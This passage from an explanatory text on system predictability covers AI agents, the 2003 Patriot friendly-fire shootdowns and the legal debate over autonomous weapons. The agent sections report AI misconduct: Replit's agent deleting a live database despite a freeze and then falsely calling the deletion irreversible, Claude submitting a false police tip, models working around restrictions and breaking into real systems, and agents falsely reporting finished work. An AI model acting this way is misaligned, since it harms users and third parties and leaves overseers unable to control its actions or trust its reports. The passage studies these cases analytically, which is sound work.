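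Simulated users are a poor substitute for people, although using them to fill the gaps in the table would be cheap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people who carried out customer-service tasks with an AI agent to 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, supplied information more readily and seldom showed frustration. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers, and they rated its service more favourably than real people did, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate the mismatch between what people expect and what the agent does.

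None of these studies settles whether more capable models are harder to predict. The newest models in *Humanity's First Exam* are more consistent, which should make them easier to predict. But their errors are also rarer, which makes those errors harder to learn about, as with Autopilot. Someone who asked GPT-6.2 Astra 20 random questions from the test would have about a 64% chance of seeing no mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, is right 68.7% of the time, so its user would have about a one in 1,800 chance of seeing no mistakes and would soon learn to check its work.

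Researchers could test this directly by asking people, before they send their own real requests, how likely the model is to do what they want. The researchers could then run each request several times, have the same people judge the results, and repeat the study with successive models. If accuracy rose but people became worse at predicting which requests would fail, greater capability would have made the models harder to predict where prediction matters most.

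## AI agents that act beyond what their users intended

A user can ignore a poor answer from a language model that misunderstood a question, but an AI agent that misunderstands an instruction may already have sent the email or deleted the file. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around it. The harness gives the model the task, carries out the action the model chooses, such as opening a web page or running a command, and returns the result so the model can choose the next action. This loop can run until the task ends without anyone approving the individual steps.

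A short instruction leaves most of an agent's steps open. Someone who tells an agent to tidy up a customer list has not said what counts as a duplicate, whether to keep former customers, or whether to save a copy first. Suppose the job involves 50 such choices, and the agent has a 98% chance of making each one the way the user wanted. If the choices are independent, it has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting them all right. In a chat, the user could correct a wrong guess in the next message, but an agent may make all 50 choices before the user looks.

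### Misreadings, extra actions and false reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicates from a customer list. If the agent merges the records of two different customers called Maria Lopez, it has misread the request. If it also emails every customer to confirm their address, it has done more than the user asked. If the merging program crashes halfway through but the agent reports that the list is clean, it has made a false report.

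A clearer instruction might have prevented the merger, and an agent without access to email could not have written to the customers. False reports are harder to deal with because people rely on an agent's reports to find its other mistakes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from two coding agents and two toolkits for building agents. They found 255 failures that depended on both a particular response from the model and the way the harness handled it. In 108 of these, or 42%, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result with no error message.

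In one of these silent errors, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the data being sent. The user had never given it permission to use the necessary tools, and the harness had no record that it had used them. In another case, the harness shortened a long history and left out the edits Codex had already made, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. In a third case, a secondary Codex agent misread what it was given. It received a copy of the main agent's history, with a note that the next message contained its own task, but it ignored the note, acted as the main agent and created more agents.

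Silent errors made up 68% of the Codex cases but only 11% of those from the toolkit LangChain, where most failures were crashes. Crashes are hard to miss, but to discover that Codex had not run its checks, the user had to compare its account with the log of what it did. Bug reports therefore probably undercount silent errors, just as pilot surveys undercount automation surprises.

### The deleted Replit database

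In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin tried to restore the data and succeeded.

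The deletion went beyond what he had asked, and the claim that he could not undo it was false. If he had believed it, he might have lost data he could have recovered in minutes. A clearer request would probably not have helped, because a freeze leaves little to interpret.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent produced a message saying that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated the explanation after the event, just as it had generated the wrong statement about restoring the data.

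Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and worked on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. The separation is the stronger fix because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. An agent that ignores a freeze can still ruin the development database, but it can't reach the live one to delete it.

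### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In 2026 a similar problem affected people uninvolved in the agent's work. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled it in, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to remember someone who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site contained no description of the killer.

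An Anthropic AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates when the model sent the tip, the company found it and the police heard about it.

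| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Most of the delay was in detection. The police did not notice the tip either, because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached homicide investigators.

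The model arguably did what the instructions required, since filling in a form is an obvious example of a task on a web page that has one. A person given the same instructions would probably have understood, without being told, that they should not invent evidence about a murder. The mismatch was therefore mainly normative, because an engineer who had thought about police websites might have predicted the tip but would still have objected to it.

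The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites run by US federal, state or local agencies. In another case, which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also describes, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. In other cases, models worked around technical restrictions.

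Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction to finish the task instead of stopping. Persistence also makes agents useful, because an agent that gave up at the first error message would finish very little. But it is hard to distinguish an obstacle that the user would want the agent to get past, such as a broken link, from one that somebody put there to keep it out. Persistence does not describe the police tip well, because in the published account nothing was stopping the model from finishing its task.

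Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable. The tip did little damage because it was labelled as spam, for reasons the police did not explain, but Anthropic had not noticed it in time to prevent harm. The police had not agreed to take part in the test, and another false tip might have taken up a week of a detective's time.

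Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), it also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Access is to stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these behaviours. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

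Testing agents without internet access protects outsiders from the tests, but not from agents in ordinary use, many of which need the live web. It also makes the tests less realistic, so they may miss some mistakes agents make on real websites.

### How often agents overstep

How often agents do things nobody asked for depends heavily on the task, so an overall rate is hard to give. One of the highest published figures comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

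That is 21% of runs, and there were so few runs that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But the task was to get past defences, and the institute ran the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models, so an agent that books restaurants should overstep far less often.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much lower rate, though the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. The scan counted only break-ins, and many of the tests may have given the model little opportunity for one.

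The scan also missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other cases as serious, though the search could find only what its designers had thought to look for. The company published the results on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip.

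In all four break-ins, the people running the test had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In the robot-planning research, the robot often had the correct map while the person had a wrong one. In these break-ins, both Claude and the people running the test had wrong information about the test environment.

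*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a two-week study in which 20 AI researchers interacted with a small group of agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, files, lasting memories and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some of the researchers' requests were ordinary, and others were attempts to make the agents fail. The paper reports 11 cases in which something went wrong.

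In one case, someone other than the agent's owner emailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its whole local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner lost a working email system, and the message was still on the email provider's server. In another case, an agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but forwarded the entire email, including the number, when asked to.

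In these cases, several people were giving the agents instructions, a difficulty Lemkin did not have. An owner may expect an agent to obey only its owner, while everyone else who writes to it expects a helpful reply. The study shows that such failures can arise within two weeks from ordinary tools like email and chat, but not how common they are, since the researchers were looking for them and tested only a few agents.

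### When to ask and when to act

An agent could prevent many of these surprises by asking first. If it asks before every action, the user always knows what it will do next but has to keep answering. At 15 seconds per answer, a job with 200 actions would take 50 minutes of the user's time. Asking fewer questions makes the work faster but leaves more of it to the agent's judgement.

A simple rule is to ask whenever the expected cost of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of a question. If the agent has a probability p of guessing correctly, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c, it should ask when

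(1 − p) × L > c.

The table assumes that answering a question costs the user one minute.

| Decision | Cost of a wrong guess | The agent should ask unless it is at least |
|---|---|---|
| What to name a new file | 2 minutes | 50% sure |
| How to lay out a report | 20 minutes | 95% sure |
| Whether to delete a database | 10 hours | 99.8% sure |

The same agent should therefore guess freely about file names and almost never about deletions. But the rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 99.9% confident about deletions but right only 95% of the time will delete the wrong thing in one case in 20 without asking. The agent also has to recognise that there is a decision to make. Nothing in the published account suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the police form differently from any other form.

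Frequent permission requests also lose their value when people stop reading them. In *Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. About 13 in 14 requests therefore delayed the job without changing what the agent did. Some of these requests were still worthwhile because the user checked the action carefully, but other approvals were probably mistakes by people who approved without checking. Bainbridge's point about monitoring also applies here, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is less likely to notice a harmful one.

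Anthropic responded by having a second model review the agent's actions and block the risky ones, so that users see fewer permission requests. In the company's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Catching the other 43 is a large improvement for someone who had turned off permission requests altogether, but someone who used to read every request carefully might be worse off.

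Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how much freedom people give Claude Code. In about 20% of sessions, new users let it run without approving each action. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But these experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead.

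This could also be a difference between people, because users who never trusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Even if experience did make users more trusting, it justifies less trust than it might seem to. By the calculation used earlier for Autopilot, 750 sessions without a serious failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 250 sessions.

Agents also contribute to their own supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The same study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would interrupt a 250-action job about twice, and it would have asked before the police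 tip. But this rule would not prevent an agent from wasting hours on reversible work that the user didn't want.

Developers can't easily work out how many questions an agent should ask by testing it on simulated users, because simulated users seldom give up as real people do. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, gave language models 735 real conversations and asked them to predict when the person would stop. GPT 5.4 picked the right moment 3.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 10.7%. An agent that asks 12 questions may do well with a simulated customer who answers them all, but lose a real customer after four.

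### Useful information that agents ignore

Agents can also disappoint their users by sticking too closely to the expected way of working. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) by placing complete solutions where agents could find them. In two of the three sets of tasks, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, the help text for the agent's tools listed a command that would return the full solution. They counted how often each agent came across the solution and how often it opened, ran or requested it.

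| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used or examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work on a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (email, notes and calendars) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The ranges cover three models. The most extreme result came from gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The description of the AppWorld command appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but it used the command in 0.5%. Having the answer available therefore helped surprisingly little, raising that model's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on the software repairs.

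A user might reasonably want an agent to leave such a file alone, because using it could be like copying from an answer key, and a file with that name could also be a trap. Low use of the solutions is therefore not always a failure. But in every setup the researchers compared, adding a convenient editing tool made agents better at the repairs and less likely to examine a solution they had come across, which would be odd if they were avoiding the files on principle. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with the tool fall back on familiar ways of using it instead of looking around first.

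Agents examined the planted solutions more often when they did more computation before each action. On Terminal-Bench, the chance that gpt-oss-120b would examine a solution it had found rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. Explicit instructions to investigate every file also helped. The instructions that worked best with the planted solutions also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, which had no solutions to copy. That suggests the agents had been missing legitimate information too. Even with the best settings, they ignored the solutions in most runs. These models are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones may do better.

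Training had a mixed effect, which is relevant to whether adaptable systems are harder to predict. The researchers trained one version of a model on tasks like AppWorld's and another on a broader range of command-line work, then gave both versions the AppWorld tasks with the solutions available.

| | Trained on AppWorld tasks | Trained on broader tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single attempt | 44.2% | 34.5% |
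| Solved at least once in ten attempts | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Examined the solution at least once in ten attempts | 26.9% | 41.5% |

The narrowly trained model was more dependable on a single attempt, but it tried less varied approaches, so it benefited less from repeated attempts. A user who knows exactly which tasks will come up would prefer it. The broader model is harder to predict because it varies more between attempts, but it is more likely to solve a problem that the usual method doesn't.

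Making agents more responsive to what they find could also make them overstep more. An instruction to investigate every file would help an agent notice that a colleague had already fixed a bug, but it might lead the agent to open the colleague's private notes. Engländer and colleagues measured only the benefit. Researchers could measure both effects by placing a useful file and an off-limits one in the same folder and counting how often agents open each.

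## Autonomous weapons and the demand for predictability

A missile strike can't be reversed, unlike the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database on Replit. Many governments and humanitarian organisations therefore want to make predictability a condition for using autonomous weapons at all.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates it does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. By this definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, but a drone that flies itself to a target someone has picked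 is not.

### Why a commander has to predict

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and to take precautions. These duties fall on people, not on weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders must therefore assess every strike an autonomous weapon might make before they activate it. The assessment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active and allow for changes the commander could reasonably foresee.

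A commander who fires an ordinary guided missile has to judge one target at one place and time. If an autonomous weapon will search a valley for six hours, the commander has to judge everything there that could match its target profile. That might include a truck carrying soldiers in the morning and a farmer's family by the afternoon.

This argument depends on when an attack legally begins, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated, because no human judgement is guaranteed after that. Anyone who thinks each strike is a new attack has to explain who assesses whether it is lawful. That could be an operator who watches the weapon and can stop it, which is how armed forces use almost all autonomous weapons today. The US Army's Patriot system had such operators in 2003.

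### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot fires missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls an engineer telling him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

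Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should have answered automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

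The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria were based on such missiles from around the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The crew's training had emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system over spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

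The Tornado's crew also wrongly expected their identification system to be working. They had checked its switches and did not know that it had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. They therefore had no reason to use the procedure for flying home without a working system.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that a reply from the aircraft would have prevented the shooting, but it also listed Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training as contributing factors. Repairing only the Tornado's equipment would have left Patriot just as likely to misclassify the next aircraft that failed to reply.

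Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, apparently so they could check a target again before the system fired. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

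This resembles the error that probably caused the Strasbourg crash, because the command's effect depended on a mode the officer did not know about or had forgotten. The standby precaution had also created the situation in which getting ready meant firing.

The military investigation found soldiers had violated standard procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley thought that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that the officer did not deserve the reprimand an Army board recommended.

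### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

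Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only two of those flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. A crew could correctly believe that the system almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, and still be far too confident that it was right each time it reported a missile.

Patriot's automation would have been better suited to a war with heavier missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, those mistakes would have been about 0.2% of its engagements. The board similarly observed that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, which was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

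The board recommended fixing the identification equipment, sharing more information between air defence systems and giving operators more control. More control is difficult to provide against ballistic missiles because, according to Hawley, intercepting them is too fast and complex for people to take part directly. After the second shooting, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. That made another mistake much less likely, but it might also have stopped the units from firing at a real missile in time. This risk was never tested, because no more Iraqi missiles arrived.

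The Army general who asked for a review of the shootings had described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions, included similar incidents in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and he doubted that people could supervise such a system reliably.

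Bainbridge's argument about fading skills also applies here. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. A supervisor without that ability has little basis for overruling the machine.

Air defences have continued to hit friendly aircraft. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), although a friendly-fire loss alone is not enough to establish that automation failed.

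### How the proposed rules treat predictability

The ICRC (2021) asked governments to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on the rest.

The ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so the first ban can't require perfect foresight. The ICRC gives two reasons for this unpredictability. The user does not know what the weapon will encounter, and if the weapon relies on machine learning, even an expert may struggle to work out how it will respond. The ban would cover any weapon that nobody can understand well enough, and the use of a better-understood weapon in conditions where its user cannot foresee the effects.

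The standard applies both to the people who review the weapon's legality and to those who use it. An engineer who knew Patriot's classification criteria could perhaps have predicted that the system would classify a descending jet as a missile, but that would not have helped the crew. According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, users need to know how the sensors work, what could trigger a strike by mistake and how the weapon would react to enemy deception.

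The ICRC does not say how much understanding is enough. When it published its proposal, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Defense One (2021) that he expected debate over what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, relies more on testing and approval. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Senior officials must approve some kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

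The directive therefore treats predictability mainly as something developers demonstrate in tests, and it sets no required level. Its standard for human judgement is also flexible, since what is "appropriate" can differ from one weapon to another. Hawley's experience is a reason for caution about such wording. He wrote that Patriot and similar systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In practice, people considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He was writing before the 2023 revision, so his account is not evidence of how well the current directive works.

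International negotiators have not settled the question either. In 2019 a UN group of government experts affirmed that human judgement is essential to using autonomous weapons lawfully. Drafts the group debated in 2025 called for human judgement and control suited to the context and included limits on targets, duration and area, but still left open how much a commander must be able to foresee.

On 21 November 2026, the 128 states at a UN conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban. Arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel objected, so it is still undecided whether the rules will be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming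 to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

A weapon could meet an agreed definition of predictability and still be unlawful. A weapon that reliably destroys every truck it detects is easy to predict, but using it on a road full of refugees would be illegal.

### Limits on targets, area, duration and learning

The ICRC's proposed limits would make an autonomous weapon's behavior easier to predict by restricting the situations it can encounter, much as an operational design domain does for a self-driving car.

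| Limit | How it helps the commander predict | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars | Their status seldom depends on who is using them that day | The software may mistake something else for a target |
| A small area | There are fewer objects to assess | Vehicles can enter from outside |
| A short period | Circumstances have less time to change | Some changes take only seconds |
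| No learning that alters targeting during an attack | The weapon keeps the targeting rules the commander assessed | Fixed rules may not suit new conditions |

Limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose civilian vehicles resembling the target appear at random, at an average rate of one per 100 square kilometres per hour. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will meet an average of ten. One that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour will meet an average of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of meeting any. That may still be too high, so the ICRC also wants to confine these weapons to places without civilians, such as a fenced military site or open sea far from shipping lanes.

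The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people because a person's legal status can change quickly. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack, and a sensor may not detect this change. No limit on how long the weapon operates could be short enough to solve this problem.

Learning during an attack creates a different problem, because a weapon that a commander assessed correctly at noon could by two o'clock be striking things that would not have triggered it earlier. The ICRC has a similar concern about complex swarms, in which interactions between many machines can produce behaviour that people can forecast only as probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would probably already be illegal if they relied on machine learning.

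Commanders already accept some uncertainty when they fire artillery, because shells scatter, but with a swarm they may also be uncertain what it will attack. A gunner chooses the point around which the shells will fall and knows roughly how far they will scatter.

Existing autonomous weapons operate under many of these limits. Most are used against objects such as missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians, and many stay in one place. In 2003 the Patriot system was supposed to fire only at missiles, yet it shot down two aircraft. A limit on targets works only as well as the weapon can recognise them, which is why the British inquiry called for much narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

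### What commanders and enemies need to predict

The strongest objection to demanding predictability is that enemies can exploit it. If a drone attacks anything with the radar signature of a certain vehicle, the enemy can put out decoys or disguise the real vehicles. If it always shuts down after an hour, the enemy can wait. A weapon with fixed rules may also become useless when the enemy changes equipment or tactics, whereas one that learned during the attack might keep working. Patriot gives this objection some support, because its rules were poorly suited to the war it was used in.

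However, commanders and enemies need to predict different things. Suppose a drone searches a military airfield for radars and picks one of four routes at random. An enemy trying to ambush it will guess the route correctly a quarter of the time. The commander can't guess the route any better, but knows that the drone will stay over the airfield, attack only radars and stop after an hour. Those are the facts the legal assessment requires.

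A commander can also keep the weapon's exact target profile secret. The secrecy may not last, because an enemy can learn the profile from wreckage and from watching repeated attacks.

A weapon that is easy to deceive is not predictable in the ICRC's sense. If the enemy can lure it into striking a bus, the commander using it can't foresee the weapon's effects without knowing what the enemy will do. Directive 3000.09 addresses this danger by requiring tests against opponents who adapt.

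The objection about changing conditions is harder to answer. People can update and retest a weapon between attacks, so the commander can still assess it. But if testing takes a month and the enemy changes its vehicles' appearance every week, the weapon will always be out of date. Armed forces that insist on predictability may therefore have to give up some effectiveness, or use weapons whose targets a person selects.

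An enemy should also be able to predict some of what a weapon will do. A soldier who wants to surrender needs to know what will stop the weapon from firing, but the ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to signal surrender. Friendly pilots also need to know where it is safe to fly. The Tornado's crew followed the published procedure for returning to base, but its planners had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or where they could fire.

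## General arguments that some mismatch must remain

In all eight cases, some mismatch remained after the repairs. More work might remove it, but researchers in engineering, statistics, computer science and voting theory have argued on general grounds that some mismatch would remain however much work engineers did. Most of these arguments prove less than they may seem to, and each has a reply that makes the problem smaller.

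### No specification covers everything

Engineers build a system from a specification, a written statement of what it should do. Its writers have limited time and knowledge, so the system will eventually meet situations they did not consider. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons. People invent new things after the system is on sale. Developers skip unlikely events to save money, and customers use the system in places the developers have never seen. Attackers look for whatever the developers missed. Conditions also combine in more ways than anyone can test.

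Suppose 30 conditions, such as rain, a dark traffic signal or a cyclist on the left, can each be present or absent. That makes 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Testing one every second would take 34 years, and ten more conditions would raise that to nearly 35,000 years.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) argues that because every system has finite resources and works in a changing world, there is a boundary to the range of events it can handle, and some events will fall outside it. A brittle system collapses when this happens, while one with "graceful extensibility" can extend its range by finding new resources or changing its priorities. In this theory, an event is a surprise if it doesn't fit the model behind the system, however often it happens. Airline crews train for engine failures, so these lie within the boundary even though they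 are rare. A flood that covers the same street every spring lies outside the boundary of a car whose designers never considered floods.

Woods also argues that people tend to be overconfident about where the boundary is. One reason is that people quietly make up for a system's weaknesses, a point Woods applies to autonomous systems in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*. Careful drivers do this with Autopilot, for example, and if a company then removes the driver, the system may turn out to be more brittle than its record suggested.

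The theory fits some of the cases well. Woods uses "saturation" for the point at which a system has used up its capacity to respond, and Waymo's remote assistance reached that point during the San Francisco power cut. But a good fit with failures is weak evidence that every system must fail. In *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) compared the theory with the history of the V250, a high-speed train that ran between Amsterdam and Brussels for less than six weeks before its operators withdrew it. They found most of the patterns the theory predicts in the records, but they had chosen the V250 because it failed, so the study can't show whether successful trains have the same patterns.

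Even an event the designers foresaw can cause trouble if they didn't write down what they wanted the system to do. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They trace the gap to the complexity of both the system and its surroundings, and to machines taking over decisions that used to rely on human judgement. For example, a specification for a driverless car has to spell out much that could be left to a human driver's common sense.

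Machine learning seems to offer a way around this because engineers can supply examples instead of rules, but they then have to show that the system learned what they meant. Burton and colleagues describe how a program might give an 83% probability that part of an image shows a pedestrian, but only 26% in the next frame, though the two frames look the same to a person.

### Testing written rules for language models

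Some AI companies write down how their language models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in such rules. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

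Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests. Three AI judges then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published rules.

| Requests (1,000 in each sample) | All five models complied | No model clearly complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
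| OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five very different answers all break a set of rules, it may be impossible to obey all the rules at once. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a rule to assume the user has good intentions often conflicted with restrictions on dangerous information. But five failures don't prove that the rules contradict each other, because a sixth answer might have complied.

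The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence that the rules are ambiguous. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge approved because the course contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions broke the rule on factual accuracy, and both readings of the rules are defensible.

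The researchers designed the requests to cause conflicts, used models that are now old, and checked compliance with only one company's rules. Their results therefore show that a long, careful specification can have gaps, but do not measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

### Restricting where the system works

A finite specification can apply to an unlimited number of situations. The rule "stop if anything is in the way" covers objects that nobody has invented yet. But its designers can't check in advance that people will like every result. For example, the rule would stop a car for an empty plastic bag. Nobody has checked how the system behaves in situations its designers didn't foresee, though it may still behave well in them.

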